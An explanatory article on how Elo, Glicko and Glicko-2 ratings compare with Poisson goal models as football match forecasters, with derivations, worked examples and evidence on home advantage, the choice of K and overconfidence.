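# Rating systems as match forecasters: how Elo and Glicko compare with models that predict goals and points

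## What does it mean to forecast a match from past results?

Statistical match forecasting uses earlier results to estimate the probability of each possible result of the next match. Most methods belong to one of two families. Rating systems such as Elo and Glicko keep a number for each team or player, update it after every match, and convert the difference between two numbers into a probability of winning. Count-based models predict how many goals or points each side will score and derive the result from those predictions. Both families use much the same match history, so it is reasonable to compare how well they use it. Most of the evidence comes from football because it has draws, few goals and long public records.

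Suppose Redhaven play Milbrook at home in an invented fixture, and before the match a forecaster gives a 49% probability to a Redhaven win, 26% to a draw and 25% to a Milbrook win. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (Wheatcroft, 2020) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability for each of these three possible outcomes. The probabilities must sum to 100% because exactly one of the outcomes will happen. A Milbrook win wouldn't make the forecast wrong, since events with a 25% probability should happen about one time in four, and it takes a long run of matches to find out whether they do.

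### Two routes to the same three numbers

Suppose the forecaster uses a system that rates Redhaven at 1560 and Milbrook at 1540. A formula converts that gap, plus an allowance for playing at home, into an expected score of 0.62 for Redhaven. The expected score is the average result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A score of 0.62 fits the forecast above (0.49 plus half of 0.26), but it also fits a 62% chance of winning with no chance of a draw. Wheatcroft counts the lack of a draw probability as a weakness of the original Elo system, since a football forecaster needs a further step to get one.

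Suppose the forecaster instead uses a count-based model, which gives each club separate attacking and defensive strengths. From these it predicts an average of 1.5 goals for Redhaven and 1.0 for Milbrook. These averages are the two sides' expected goals. (Football analysts also use that phrase for xG, a different quantity that measures shot quality.) On the simplest assumption, that neither side's scoring affects the other's, the two averages determine the probability of every scoreline. The scores 1–0 and 1–1 have probabilities of about 12% each, and 2–0 and 2–1 about 9% each. The probabilities of all the scorelines in which Redhaven win add up to 49%, and those of the draws add up to 26%. *Alternative ranking measures to predict international football results* (Macrì Demartino, Egidi and Torelli, 2024) calls the two approaches result-based and goal-based, and points out that this kind of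 addition turns goal forecasts into result forecasts.

A forecaster can't calculate the probability of a 2–1 win, or of three or more goals in the match (46% here), from the probabilities of a win, draw and loss alone. These forecasts require a model of goals.

Rating systems and goal models also differ in their inputs. A rating based only on wins, draws and losses changes by the same amount whether Redhaven won last week's match 1–0 or 5–0. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*, object that narrow and dominant wins carry different information about a team's strength, which seems hard to dispute. A single rating also doesn't separate attack from defence, so a club that keeps winning 4–3 can end up with the same rating as one that keeps winning 1–0.

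Goals are also imperfect evidence of a team's strength. Penn and Donnelly (2022), in *Analysis of a double Poisson model for predicting football results*, argue that 8–0 and 5–0 wins show a similar level of domination, yet a goal model can rate the winner a good deal higher for the extra three goals. They found this problem with San Marino, the weakest defence in their European data. Cyprus had scored nine goals in two matches against San Marino, 36% of its goals in 27 games, and the estimate of Cyprus's attack fell sharply when Penn and Donnelly removed those matches. Wheatcroft argues more generally that goals are so rare, and so affected by luck, that a score can be a poor record of what happened on the pitch.

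In practice, rating systems and goal models overlap. A forecaster can feed goal margins into a rating, as Nguyen and Tran do, or put a rating into a goal model, as Macrì Demartino and colleagues do.

### Where the methods came from

Rating systems descend from the statistics of paired comparison, which measures items by comparing them two at a time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the line from Thurstone in 1927 and Zermelo, who wrote about chess, in 1928. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it is named after them. In it, a player's chance of winning is that player's strength divided by the sum of the two players' strengths. Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess in the early 1960s. He took the expected score from Thurstone's work, but according to *New insights into Elo algorithm for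 practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026), the updating rule was a heuristic that did not come from a formal method of estimation, and its simplicity did much to make it popular. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a version today, and so does FIFA for its world ranking of national football teams. The statistician Mark Glickman began with strengths that change over time, in the technical report *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters* (1993). His Glicko system followed in the mid-1990s. Its main innovation, according to Glickman's *Glicko-Boost*, was a second number for each player that measures how uncertain the rating is. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) explicitly criticizes Elo for treating all ratings as equally precise.

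Goal models have a separate origin. Penn and Donnelly trace the idea that football goals follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare events occur, to 1951. Later authors rejected it in favour of another distribution, but Maher (1982) returned to it in *Modelling association football scores*. He gave each team its own attacking and defensive strength and found that independent Poisson distributions described real scores reasonably well, with some small systematic errors. Maher did not go on to calculate match probabilities, but Dixon and Coles (1997) did in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, because they wanted to beat the bookmakers. They fitted their model to English matches from 1992 to 1995 and tested it against the following season's odds.

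### Home advantage

Most of Redhaven's half-goal edge over Milbrook may come from the venue. Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues (2021), in *How does spectator presence affect football?*, studied 37,888 professional matches in ten European leagues. They estimated that in 2019/20 matches with spectators, home teams on average outscored visitors by 0.33 goals and took 0.47 more points. Without that 0.33-goal advantage, Redhaven would be only 0.17 goals better than Milbrook on neutral ground, and they would be slight underdogs at Milbrook.

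So both families need an allowance for home advantage. A rating system usually adds a constant to the home side's rating before computing the expected score, and a count-based model can raise the home side's expected goals. In *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026) switched off the components of their rating model one at a time. Over all club matches, removing home advantage worsened the forecasts most.

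The cause of home advantage is less clear. Researchers have suggested crowd support, referees who favour the home side, tiring journeys and familiarity with the ground, among other things, which normally occur together. The COVID-19 pandemic separated crowd support from the others by emptying the stadiums. In the 1,006 closed-door matches that Wunderlich and colleagues examined, the extra fouls and yellow cards against away teams disappeared, but a home advantage of about 0.22 goals and 0.32 points remained. This fall of roughly a third was not statistically significant, and they concluded that crowds are not the main cause. But a thousand matches is a small sample for this purpose, and the standard error is consistent with anything from no crowd effect to one of about 0.3 points per match. *A complete season with attendance restrictions confirms the relevant contribution of spectators*,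 which covers almost 4,000 matches, supports a significant reduction in home advantage, though some remained. Wang and Qin (2023), in *The impact of crowd effects on home advantage of football matches*, reviewed 28 studies and also found a reduction, which varied by country.

A forecaster needs to know the size of home advantage, though not its cause, and the size changes over time. In the domestic leagues that Shelopugin and Sirotkin collected, home teams took about 0.65 more points per match than visitors in the early 2000s and about 0.49 more in 2018. The gap fell to 0.36 in the 2020 season, when most matches had no spectators, and had recovered only to 0.39 by 2025. A constant estimated from the whole period would overstate the home side's chances today. Penn and Donnelly, who had to forecast a tournament from results that included many pandemic matches, left home advantage out of their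 model but said it would be sensible to include it in normal times.

### Strength that changes

A team's strength also changes over time. Players get injured, managers leave, and the transfer window can remake a squad in a few weeks. Shelopugin and Sirotkin distinguish gradual change during the season from abrupt change between seasons, and they allow for larger jumps in second divisions, where squads turn over more.

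It is hard to decide how many past results to use, because older ones may describe a team that has since changed, while recent ones alone provide too little data. Penn and Donnelly faced this choice when forecasting the 2020 European Championship, held in 2021. They used matches from 16 July 2018 onwards, the day after the previous World Cup ended, reasoning that national teams tend to change after a big tournament. That left them 1,378 data points from which to estimate 108 parameters, and the uncertainty ranges for most pairs of teams overlapped. When they later tried other starting dates, they found that theirs was close to the best, at least for that tournament.

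A rating system accounts for changes in strength automatically, since each new result moves the rating and the influence of old results fades. Maher's model treated strengths as fixed. Macrì Demartino and colleagues list a series of later goal models that let attack and defence vary over time, so the two families now differ only in how complex a model each needs to track these changes.

### Ranking teams and forecasting matches

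A rating is a number on a scale. The usual way to get a ranking is to sort teams by their ratings, which leaves only their order. A forecast depends on the size of the gap between teams, and a ranking by itself can't show whether the second team is just behind the first or far behind.

Rankings and ratings also serve different purposes. Rankings help to decide promotion, relegation and the format of competitions. Glickman (2025) notes in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that ratings help organisers to choose competitors for elite events, match online players of similar strength and let players follow their own progress. A system can do these jobs tolerably well and still forecast poorly. Shelopugin and Sirotkin, who propose a rival system, criticise the coefficients of UEFA, European football's governing body, because a win over a weak opponent counts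 as much as a win over a strong one. FIFA's ranking accounts for the opponent but not for where the match was played, and it weights matches by fixed importance coefficients that were not estimated from data. It also credits the winner of a penalty shoot-out with 0.75 and the loser with 0.5, a total of 1.25 instead of the 1 shared in any other match, so teams that often reach the knockout rounds collect more points than their results justify.

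Szczecinski argues that even a well-designed rating gives a worse forecast than it should when win probabilities are taken directly from the formula that updates the ratings. Any rating is estimated from a limited number of matches, and the formula doesn't account for the error in that estimate. Szczecinski proposes leaving the ranking alone and fitting a separate model, with its own scale and home advantage, to turn rating gaps into probabilities. This forecast substantially better than the usual practice of using one formula both to update ratings and to predict results. Applying the method to six years of FIFA's men's ranking also showed that the great majority of teams had ratings that had not yet settled.

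Forecasting can still be a useful check on a ranking. Nobody can observe a team's true strength to see whether its position in a table is right, but anyone can compare a forecast with the result. *A comparison of rating systems for competitive women's beach volleyball* applies this idea to a sport whose official ranking helps decide who goes to the Olympics. It tunes several alternative ratings, including Elo and Glicko, by how well they predict matches, and then uses them to rank the teams.

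### Testing on later matches

Any model with enough adjustable parameters can be made to fit past results. The test of a forecast is how well it does out-of-sample, on matches not used to fit the model, and in sport the order of those matches matters.

Suppose Redhaven sell their best striker in January and collapse in the spring. A researcher who tests a model on a random fifth of the season's matches and fits it on the rest will use some of the spring defeats to forecast some of the December matches. Its forecasts will be lower for Redhaven before anybody could have known about the sale, and it will score better than any real forecaster could have. Nguyen and Tran avoid this with rolling-origin evaluation. They go through eight seasons of the English Premier League in date order, forecast each match from earlier ones only, and keep the last three seasons for the final evaluation.

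Shelopugin and Sirotkin do the same on a far larger scale. They estimated their model's parameters, such as the size of home advantage in each league, on about 912,000 earlier matches, then froze them and tested the model on about 315,000 matches from 2021 onwards. The ratings kept changing after every match during the test, as they would in real use, so each forecast used only the results available by that day.

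Testing a forecaster takes many matches because the score of a single match, counted as 1, 0.5 or 0, varies so much. Shelopugin and Sirotkin calculate that the average over 100 matches still has a standard error of about 0.044, which is larger than many of the errors a forecaster would hope to detect. Reducing it to 0.0044 takes about 10,000 matches.

The other way to rule out hindsight is to publish forecasts in advance. Penn and Donnelly entered their forecasts for the European Championship in a Royal Statistical Society competition before the tournament began, and they won. But this was only one tournament, and they accept that their simple model may have done well partly because there were few surprises.

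## How does Elo turn results into a win probability?

Elo consists of two formulas. The first turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score before the match. If d is the home side's rating minus the visitors' rating, plus a bonus for playing at home, the home side's expected score E is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The second formula adjusts the home side's rating after the match. S is the actual score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss) and K is the K-factor, the constant that sets how far one result moves a rating:

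new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

The visitors' rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total number of points stays the same.

Suppose Redhaven are rated 1600 and play at home against a club rated 1500, with a home bonus of 100 points. Then d is 200 and E is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. With K = 20, a draw changes Redhaven's rating by 20 × (0.5 − 0.76) = −5.2 points and raises the visitors' rating to 1505.2. A win would add only 4.8 points to Redhaven's rating, and a defeat would subtract 15.2. In a contest without draws, a 76% chance of gaining 4.8 points offsets a 24% chance of losing 15.2, so a correctly rated side gains nothing on average. A side rated too high tends to lose points. Holý and Černý (2026) prove this in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* for a player whose opponents all have correct ratings.

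Most of the constants are conventions. Because the formula divides by 400 and uses powers of 10, a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 0.91. The starting rating is arbitrary because only differences count. Chess organisers typically set K between 10 and 40 (Cortez and Tossounian, 2024, *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*). The home bonus also varies. The website World Football Elo Ratings uses 100 points, while Redhaven's expected score of 0.62 against Milbrook, from ratings of 1560 and 1540, corresponds to a bonus of 65.

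Draws need a further step, so the rest of this section mostly covers contests that cannot end in a draw, where the expected score is the probability of winning.

### Why the update has this form

Elo's updating rule was a heuristic, but statisticians can derive it from the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the two players' combined strength. Setting each player's strength to 10^(rating/400) gives the formula for E. A rating is therefore a strength on a logarithmic scale, and a home bonus of 100 points multiplies the home side's strength by about 1.8.

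The usual way to estimate such strengths is to find the values that make the observed results most probable. In practice, this means maximising the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood. Gradient ascent does this by repeatedly moving the estimates in the direction that increases the log-likelihood fastest. Elo takes one such step after each match.

The derivation is easier with the curve written in powers of e. The win probability is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/s)), where s = 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. This s is the logistic scale. For a single match, the log-likelihood is

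S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the win probability p is (S − p) / (p(1 − p)). The win probability changes with the rating difference at a rate of p(1 − p)/s, which is fastest in an even match. By the chain rule, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the rating difference is the product of these two, which simplifies to (S − p)/s. A step of size K × s along this gradient changes the home side's rating by K × (S − p) and the visitors' by the same amount in the opposite direction, which is the Elo update.

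The cancellation depends on the logistic curve. With another curve G, the gradient keeps an extra factor, the slope of G divided by G(1 − G). The logistic function is the only symmetric curve for which this factor is constant. Szczecinski proves this, as do Holý and Černý.

Elo used the normal curve, and the logistic curve later replaced it because the logistic was easier to compute. With the normal curve, an exact likelihood step multiplies the gap between actual and expected score by an extra factor, which is about 1.6 in an even match and 2.5 when the favourite has a 98% chance of winning. The same gap would therefore change the ratings about 50% more in the very uneven match, but Elo's rule leaves out this factor. Szczecinski doesn't think the omission matters much in practice, since updating ratings one match at a time is only an approximate way to maximise the likelihood anyway.

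### Choosing K: speed against noise

Suppose a club is really 100 points better than its rating. In a fairly even match, its expected score is too low by about 100/(4s), or 0.14, so with K = 20 it gains about 2.9 points on average. That closes 2.9% of the gap, and each later match closes about the same share, K/(4s), of what remains. Szczecinski therefore gives the time constant as 4s/K, which is the number of matches a team needs for its rating error to shrink to 37% of its original size. As a rule of thumb, ratings have settled on average after two or three time constants.

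However, luck keeps disturbing the ratings. In an even match without draws, the actual score is 0.5 above or below the expected score, so the result moves each rating K/2 points up or down at random. This adds K²/4 to the rating's variance, while the pull back towards the true strength removes a fraction K/(2s) of the existing variance. The two effects balance when the variance is sK/2.

Szczecinski checked this formula by simulating 30 players with fixed strengths who met random opponents, and repeated the whole exercise 200 times. The formula was close for an average K of 20 and somewhat low for K = 60:

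| | K = 20 | K = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant (4s/K) | 35 matches | 12 matches |
| Two to three time constants | 70–104 matches | 23–35 matches |
| Variance after settling, by formula (sK/2) | 1,740 | 5,220 |
| Variance after settling, in simulation | 1,762 | 5,807 |
| Standard deviation of one rating, by formula | 42 points | 72 points |
| Standard deviation of the gap between two ratings, by formula | 59 points | 102 points |

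A club in a 20-team league plays 38 league matches a season. At K = 20, a promoted club with a badly wrong starting rating would need two or three seasons to correct it. At K = 60, it would need less than one season, but the random error in the rating gap between two clubs would then be as large as a typical home bonus.

More matches don't remove this noise while K stays fixed. Cortez and Tossounian prove that the ratings approach a stable distribution exponentially fast and then keep fluctuating within it. For small K, the average distance from the true strengths is at most of order √K, so halving the error requires cutting K to about a quarter, and the ratings then take about four times as many matches to settle. They assume constant strengths and completely random pairings. In their model, a long enough run of luck can produce any rating, but extreme ratings are exponentially rare.

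Szczecinski calculates that two players' ratings should be at least √(Ks) points apart to say with about 84% confidence which player is better. Even at K = 10, that is 42 points. On FIDE's chess list of March 2026, neighbours in the top 20 were less than 20 points apart, too close to say with that confidence which was better.

Averaging a player's rating over many matches can reduce the noise. In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) calculate how quickly such averages approach the true strengths when those strengths are constant. They first discard an initial stretch of matches, which rating bodies don't usually do. A long average suits football less well because it includes ratings earned by earlier squads.

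If strengths never changed, it would be best to keep reducing K over time. Zanetti (2026), in *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains*, analyses the more realistic case in which strengths drift. The bound on the squared error is then the sum of a drift term, which shrinks as K grows, and a noise term, which grows with K. This sum is smallest when K is proportional to the square root of the drift, so K should double if strengths drift four times as fast. The constants in the bound are far too loose to determine whether K should be 15 or 30, so forecasters have to tune it on past matches. The result also assumes that strengths never jump, but a busy transfer window can easily cause a jump. Zanetti's version for averaged ratings does allow occasional jumps, as long as the expected drift is small.

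### Why raw Elo probabilities are too extreme

A forecaster who puts noisy ratings into the expected-score formula will be overconfident, even if the formula is exactly right for true strengths.

Part of the reason is selection. In most competitions, large differences in true strength are rarer than small ones, so among matches with a 200-point rating gap, luck has widened the gap more often than it has narrowed it. Szczecinski shows that if true strengths and rating errors are normally distributed, the true gap is on average the rating gap divided by 1 + v/w, where v is the variance of the rating error and w is the variance of the true strengths. In the simulation, the strengths had a standard deviation of about 123 points, so at K = 60 the divisor is 1.34, and a 134-point rating gap corresponds to a true gap of about 100 points on average.

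The curve's shape adds to the problem because it flattens as the gap grows, so uncertainty about the gap pulls the right forecast towards one half. If the true gap is equally likely to be 100 or 300 points, the expected scores are 0.64 and 0.85, which average 0.74. The formula gives 0.76 for the middle value of 200.

This is consistent with another theorem of Cortez and Tossounian, which shows that a player's expected score is correct on average over all opponents and all random fluctuations in the ratings. A forecaster has only today's ratings, and the largest gaps between them are the most likely to be partly due to luck.

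Szczecinski's separate forecasting formula corrects this problem. To fit it, a forecaster takes past matches with the ratings before each one, and finds the scale and home advantage that would have given the lowest log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result). In the simulation, the best scale was 13% wider than the nominal one at K = 20 and 45% wider at K = 60. In 2011, Sonas had found a similar discrepancy of about 25% by tabulating actual scores, but he did not trace it to errors in the ratings. Using the wider scale to update the ratings as well would be pointless, because the ratings would spread out to match.

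Home advantage needs its own adjustment. A system estimates it from all matches, so the estimate is much less noisy than the gap between two particular teams and should shrink much less. In the simulation it shrank by only about 6% at K = 60, measured on the scale of the curve's exponent. With both corrections, Redhaven's expected score would fall from 0.76 to about 0.72.

Refitting improved accuracy modestly. Always forecasting 50% gives a log loss of 0.69. At K = 60, refitting lowered the simulated log loss from 0.62 to 0.60. At K = 20, the log loss was 0.59 with or without refitting, so the smaller K with no correction beat the larger K with the best correction. But the simulation favours a small K because its players never changed in strength. A real forecaster may need a large K to track changes in the teams' strength, and then the correction is worth making.

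### The FIFA ranking

Szczecinski also applied the method to 5,719 matches between men's national teams, from June 2018 to July 2024. FIFA's formula uses 600 instead of 400, which makes s about 261 points, and its K depends on the importance of the match. Szczecinski fitted the forecasting model to matches from November 2020 to November 2022 and tested it on the later ones.

Using FIFA's formula directly gave a log loss of 0.998 over wins, draws and losses, and the fully fitted model reduced it to 0.891. The direct version implies that two equal teams draw half their matches, and Szczecinski calls it a straw man. Using a more realistic draw frequency, with the matching conversion of the scale, lowered the log loss to 0.904, and adding home advantage lowered it to 0.894. Refitting the scale as well lowered it by only another 0.001, so most of the improvement has little to do with noisy ratings.

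The fitted scale was about 30% narrower than the theoretical value, which means that the rating gaps between teams were too small. Noise in settled ratings should have made the scale wider, as in the simulation, but these ratings were still spreading out from their starting values. By 2020, no team had played enough matches to complete one time constant. By 2024, 80% of teams still hadn't, and 98% had completed fewer than two.

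This slowness follows from the formula. Friendlies have a K of 5 or 10, and at K = 10 one time constant is 104 matches. With roughly 210 national teams, the average team played about 54 matches in those six years. Weak teams seldom reach the important matches with a large K, so their ratings move slowest.

Settled ratings exaggerate the differences between teams, but ratings that haven't settled can understate them. Refitting the scale corrects for whichever error is larger, so the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance which one it is.

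### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Everything so far makes the strong assumption that the Bradley–Terry model describes the contest. If A is a two-to-one favourite against B, and B is a two-to-one favourite against C, then under the model A must be a four-to-one favourite against C. The model cannot represent a player whose style troubles one particular opponent, or a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

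Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes fixed strengths, on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, Go and Scrabble. They split each set at random, estimated ratings from one half, and checked whether adding those ratings improved a new Bradley–Terry model fitted to the other half. If the model were true, the added ratings should have improved the fit only by chance. The improvement was significant for six of the sets. It was not significant for the other two, the card game Hearthstone and a collection of comparisons between language models, but a second test, designed for data with many games per player, rejected the model for those too.

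I would be surprised by any other result.

A test on more than 11 million chess games and nearly 13 million Go games can detect departures from Elo's model that are far too small to matter to a forecaster, and players who improve or decline already violate its assumption of fixed strengths. It is more useful to know how much accuracy Elo loses when the model is wrong. Elo or one of its close relatives had the lowest log loss on seven of the eight datasets, all but Hearthstone. They were compared with two richer systems that can represent cycles, though only one of those has results for chess and Go.

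Tang and colleagues explain this without assuming that Elo estimates a true model. They treat Elo as online gradient descent, a general method for making a long series of decisions. Before each match, the forecaster commits to a set of ratings. The result determines the log loss, and the forecaster then moves the ratings slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This is the same step as before, because log loss is the negative log-likelihood.

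The benchmark is the best fixed set of ratings, which can be chosen only after seeing every result. Regret is Elo's total log loss minus the benchmark's. If ratings are confined to a known range and steps shrink over time, the average regret per match over T matches among N players is at most a constant times √(N/T), so it falls towards zero as matches accumulate.

The proof assumes nothing about where the results come from, so the bound would hold even if an adversary picked them to make the forecasts do badly. Log loss is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the ratings, so whenever the current ratings do worse on a match than the benchmark would have done, the downhill step has a component towards the benchmark. Each step may overshoot slightly, but smaller steps reduce the overshoot. The ratings start at a finite distance from the benchmark and can't keep getting closer to it for ever,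 which limits the total excess loss.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound is very loose at the scale of football. With the range of ratings that Tang and colleagues use, about 870 chess-style points either side of the average, the constant is 21. After one season of a 20-team league, the bound allows an average regret of up to 4.9 per match, while a forecaster who always says 50% loses only 0.69. If all the clubs instead stay within 174 points of the average, the bound is still 0.31 after ten seasons, about fifteen times the gain from refitting the scale in the simulation at K = 60. The theorem explains why Elo can cope with a wrong model, but it gives almost no indication of how accurate Elo will be in a particular league.

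Low regret also means only that Elo forecasts nearly as well as the best fixed ratings, which may forecast badly. No single number per player will forecast well when there are many cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. If teams change a lot over ten years, one fixed rating per team for the whole decade is an easy benchmark to match.

The proof also relies on K shrinking over time, but most sports systems keep K fixed or vary it by the type of match, because a K that shrank towards zero would eventually stop the ratings from following changes in strength. With a fixed K, the proof leaves an allowance of up to K/s per match, or 0.115 at K = 20, which remains however many matches the teams play.

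A richer model can reduce the loss from misdescribing the contest, but it has more parameters to learn and usually incurs more regret while learning them. Tang and colleagues simulated 100,000 games under several rules that break the Bradley–Terry model. Elo did better than a system that gives every player several numbers when there were 1,000 players, and therefore few games for each, but the richer system could overtake it when there were 100. In their real data, the richer systems tended to need around 1,000 games per player to beat Elo, far more league matches than a football club plays in a decade.

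This is a reason to expect simple ratings to forecast well in football, but it doesn't show whether they forecast better or worse than goal models, which have to estimate more strengths but also use more information from each match.

Good forecasts for the matches that took place don't guarantee a correct ranking. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players in a clear order of strength, in which player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of their games, but the two never meet. Player 3 faces only the weakest player and wins 99% of the time, while player 2 faces the strongest player, who nearly always wins, and player 4, a fairly close rival. Even with unlimited data, the best-fitting ratings put player 3 about 645 points above player 2 on the chess scale, which implies that player 3 has a 98% chance of beating player 2, even though player 2 is stronger.

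A full league season largely avoids this problem because every club plays every other club equally often, so the best-fitting ratings rank the clubs in the same order as their average win rates. International football is more vulnerable because national teams play most of their matches within their own continent, so the ratings of different continents depend on relatively few matches between them.

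## What do Glicko and Glicko-2 gain by tracking uncertainty?

Suppose two chess players are both rated 1700, and the first beats the second. Under the US Chess Federation's version of Elo, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. But the winner may have just returned after many years away, while the loser plays every weekend. Mark Glickman used this example, quoted in *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, to explain that Elo ignores how reliable each rating is. The winner's old rating is poor evidence of their present strength, so one result should change it a lot. The loser's rating should change less, because it reflects a long recent record and losing to someone of unknown strength is weak evidence against it.

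Glicko gives each player a rating and a rating deviation (RD). It models the player's strength as a normal distribution, with the rating as the mean and the RD as the standard deviation. A player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 50 has about a 95% chance of having a true strength between 1402 and 1598.

### The Glicko update

Glicko approximates Bayesian updating. It starts with a distribution for each player's strength, then shifts and narrows that distribution using match results. It groups matches into rating periods, such as a month or a tournament, and processes each group together.

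At the start of a period the deviation grows, because the player's strength may have changed since the last one:

RD = √(old RD² + c²)

The constant c is the typical change in strength over one period. Glickman caps the result at 350, the usual value for a new player. With c = 30, if a player stops playing with an RD of 50, it rises to 58 after one period and 107 after ten.

Next comes a discount for the opponent's uncertainty. With s for the logistic scale of about 174 points, as before,

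g(RD) = 1 / √(1 + 3RD² / (π²s²))

This looks arbitrary, but it has a simple meaning. The logistic curve is equivalent to adding random luck to every match, with a standard deviation of πs/√3, or 315 points. Doubt about the opponent's strength adds more variance, and g is 315 divided by the combined standard deviation. It is close to 1 for an opponent with a precise rating and 0.67 for one with an RD of 350. If d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score is

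E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g × d/400))

The new deviation and the new rating follow from sums over the period's matches, where S is again the actual score:

1 / new RD² = 1 / RD² + (1/s²) × sum of g²E(1 − E)

new rating = rating + (new RD² / s) × sum of g(S − E)

The last line is Elo's update with a discount g and with new RD²/s in place of K. So each player has their own K-factor, which is large while the rating is uncertain and shrinks as results accumulate. The opponent's uncertainty also matters. *Rating formulae for ICCF system 2025* (2025), a document for correspondence chess, explains that a result against an opponent with few rated games should not change a player's rating much.

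Elo moves a rating up the slope of the log-likelihood with a fixed step size. Glicko also uses the curvature to set the step size, which makes its update a single step of the Newton–Raphson method for finding a maximum. One step doesn't reach the exact maximum, but it keeps the arithmetic short. Glickman still uses a single step in a newer system whose draw probabilities depend on the players' strengths.

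### A worked example

In Glickman's published example, a player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 200 plays three games in one period, beating the weakest opponent and losing to the other two.

| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | g | Expected score | Result | Rating change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | 0.995 | 0.639 | Win | +47.4 |
| 1550 | 100 | 0.953 | 0.432 | Loss | −54.3 |
| 1700 | 300 | 0.724 | 0.303 | Loss | −28.9 |

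The three games reduce the RD from 200 to 151.4. Dividing 151.4² by s gives an effective K of 132, and the changes add up to −35.9, for a new rating of 1464. Elo with K = 20 would have lowered the rating by only 6 points. The 95% range still runs from 1167 to 1761, so the player's strength remains very uncertain after three games.

The discount matters most for upsets. A win over the 1700 player would have added 67 points, but it would have added 95 if that opponent's RD had been 30 instead of 300. The gain is smaller at an RD of 300 because the opponent's true strength may not be 1700.

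Glicko rates all the games in a period together, using the players' ratings from before it. The software library skillratings includes this example in its tests, and also processes the games one at a time. The rating then jumps to 1564 after the win and falls to 1464, with an RD of 152. Rating the games separately barely changes the final numbers here, but it does affect how the ratings look to players. The Lichess essay criticises the site for rating games one at a time, and argues for publishing stable ratings from batches of games, as US Chess and FIDE do, along with live previews.

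Glickman, as quoted in glicko2.js, advises that Glicko-2 works best with an average of at least 10–15 games per player in a rating period. In football, that is at least a quarter of a season, which is too long for a forecaster to ignore new results. Shelopugin and Sirotkin use a sensible compromise. They make the official update once a quarter, after about ten matches per team, but forecast from provisional ratings that change after every match.

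### Forecasting with two uncertain ratings

The expected score in the rating update accounts only for the opponent's rating deviation (RD). The player's own RD enters the update separately and determines how far the rating moves. A forecast must average over the uncertainty in both players' strengths, so it replaces the opponent's RD in g with √(RD₁² + RD₂²), the standard deviation of the difference between the two strengths.

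With a 200-point gap, Elo's formula gives the favourite an expected score of 0.760. Glicko's forecasting formula gives 0.755 when both players have a rating deviation (RD) of 50 and 0.702 when both have an RD of 200. Using the update formula by mistake in the second case would give 0.726, which is still too confident. The update formula can also give the two players expected scores that don't add up to 1. If the favourite has an RD of 50 and the underdog has an RD of 250, it gives 0.711 and 0.243, which add up to only 0.954. The forecasting formula gives 0.710 and 0.290.

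Tracking uncertainty corrects part of Elo's overconfidence. Szczecinski's correction stretches the scale by the same amount for every match, whereas Glicko's g flattens the curve more when the two ratings are less certain. Luck will also have exaggerated many of the largest rating gaps. Glicko limits this selection effect by moving a new player only as far from the starting rating as the results justify. Both corrections depend on accurate RDs, though. If c is too small, the RDs will be too small and the forecasts will again be too extreme.

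### Volatility

Glicko uses the same c for everyone, so between periods it adds as much uncertainty to the rating of a fast-improving teenager as to that of a veteran who has been steady for twenty years. Glickman's paper *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* points out that a fixed variance makes no allowance for sudden changes in strength. Glicko-2 replaces c with a volatility for each player, which rises after erratic results. Glickman wanted ratings to change more than usual when a player's results are out of line with the rating, and uncertainty to increase after a run of such results.

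Glicko-2 works in units of 173.7 points, so the usual starting volatility of 0.06 adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 10.4 points per period. To update the volatility, the system uses only the period's results to estimate how far the player's strength is from the old rating. Volatility rises if the square of that distance exceeds the sum of the estimate's variance, the squared rating deviation and the squared volatility, because the results are then more surprising than the existing uncertainty can explain. Otherwise it falls. In the three-game example, the results alone put the player 84 points below the old rating, when a typical discrepancy would have been about 306 points, so volatility falls from 0.06 to 0.059996.

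A constant called τ (tau) limits how fast volatility can change. In instructions reproduced in the code of gno.land's *glicko2.gno*, Glickman suggests values between 0.3 and 1.2 and recommends testing which one predicts best. The new volatility has no closed formula, so a computer has to search for it. According to Glickman's website *Glicko Ratings*, he corrected an unstable version of that search in February 2012.

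Volatility changes slowly at these settings. When a player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 50 beats ten opponents with the same rating and RD in one rating period, the player's rating rises by 61 points, but the ordinary update accounts for almost all of this. If the ratings were right, such a result would happen about once in a thousand periods. Yet the volatility increases only from 0.0600 to 0.0602 with τ = 0.5, and to 0.0612 with τ = 1.2. Even with τ = 1.2, the next period adds 10.6 points of uncertainty instead of 10.4.

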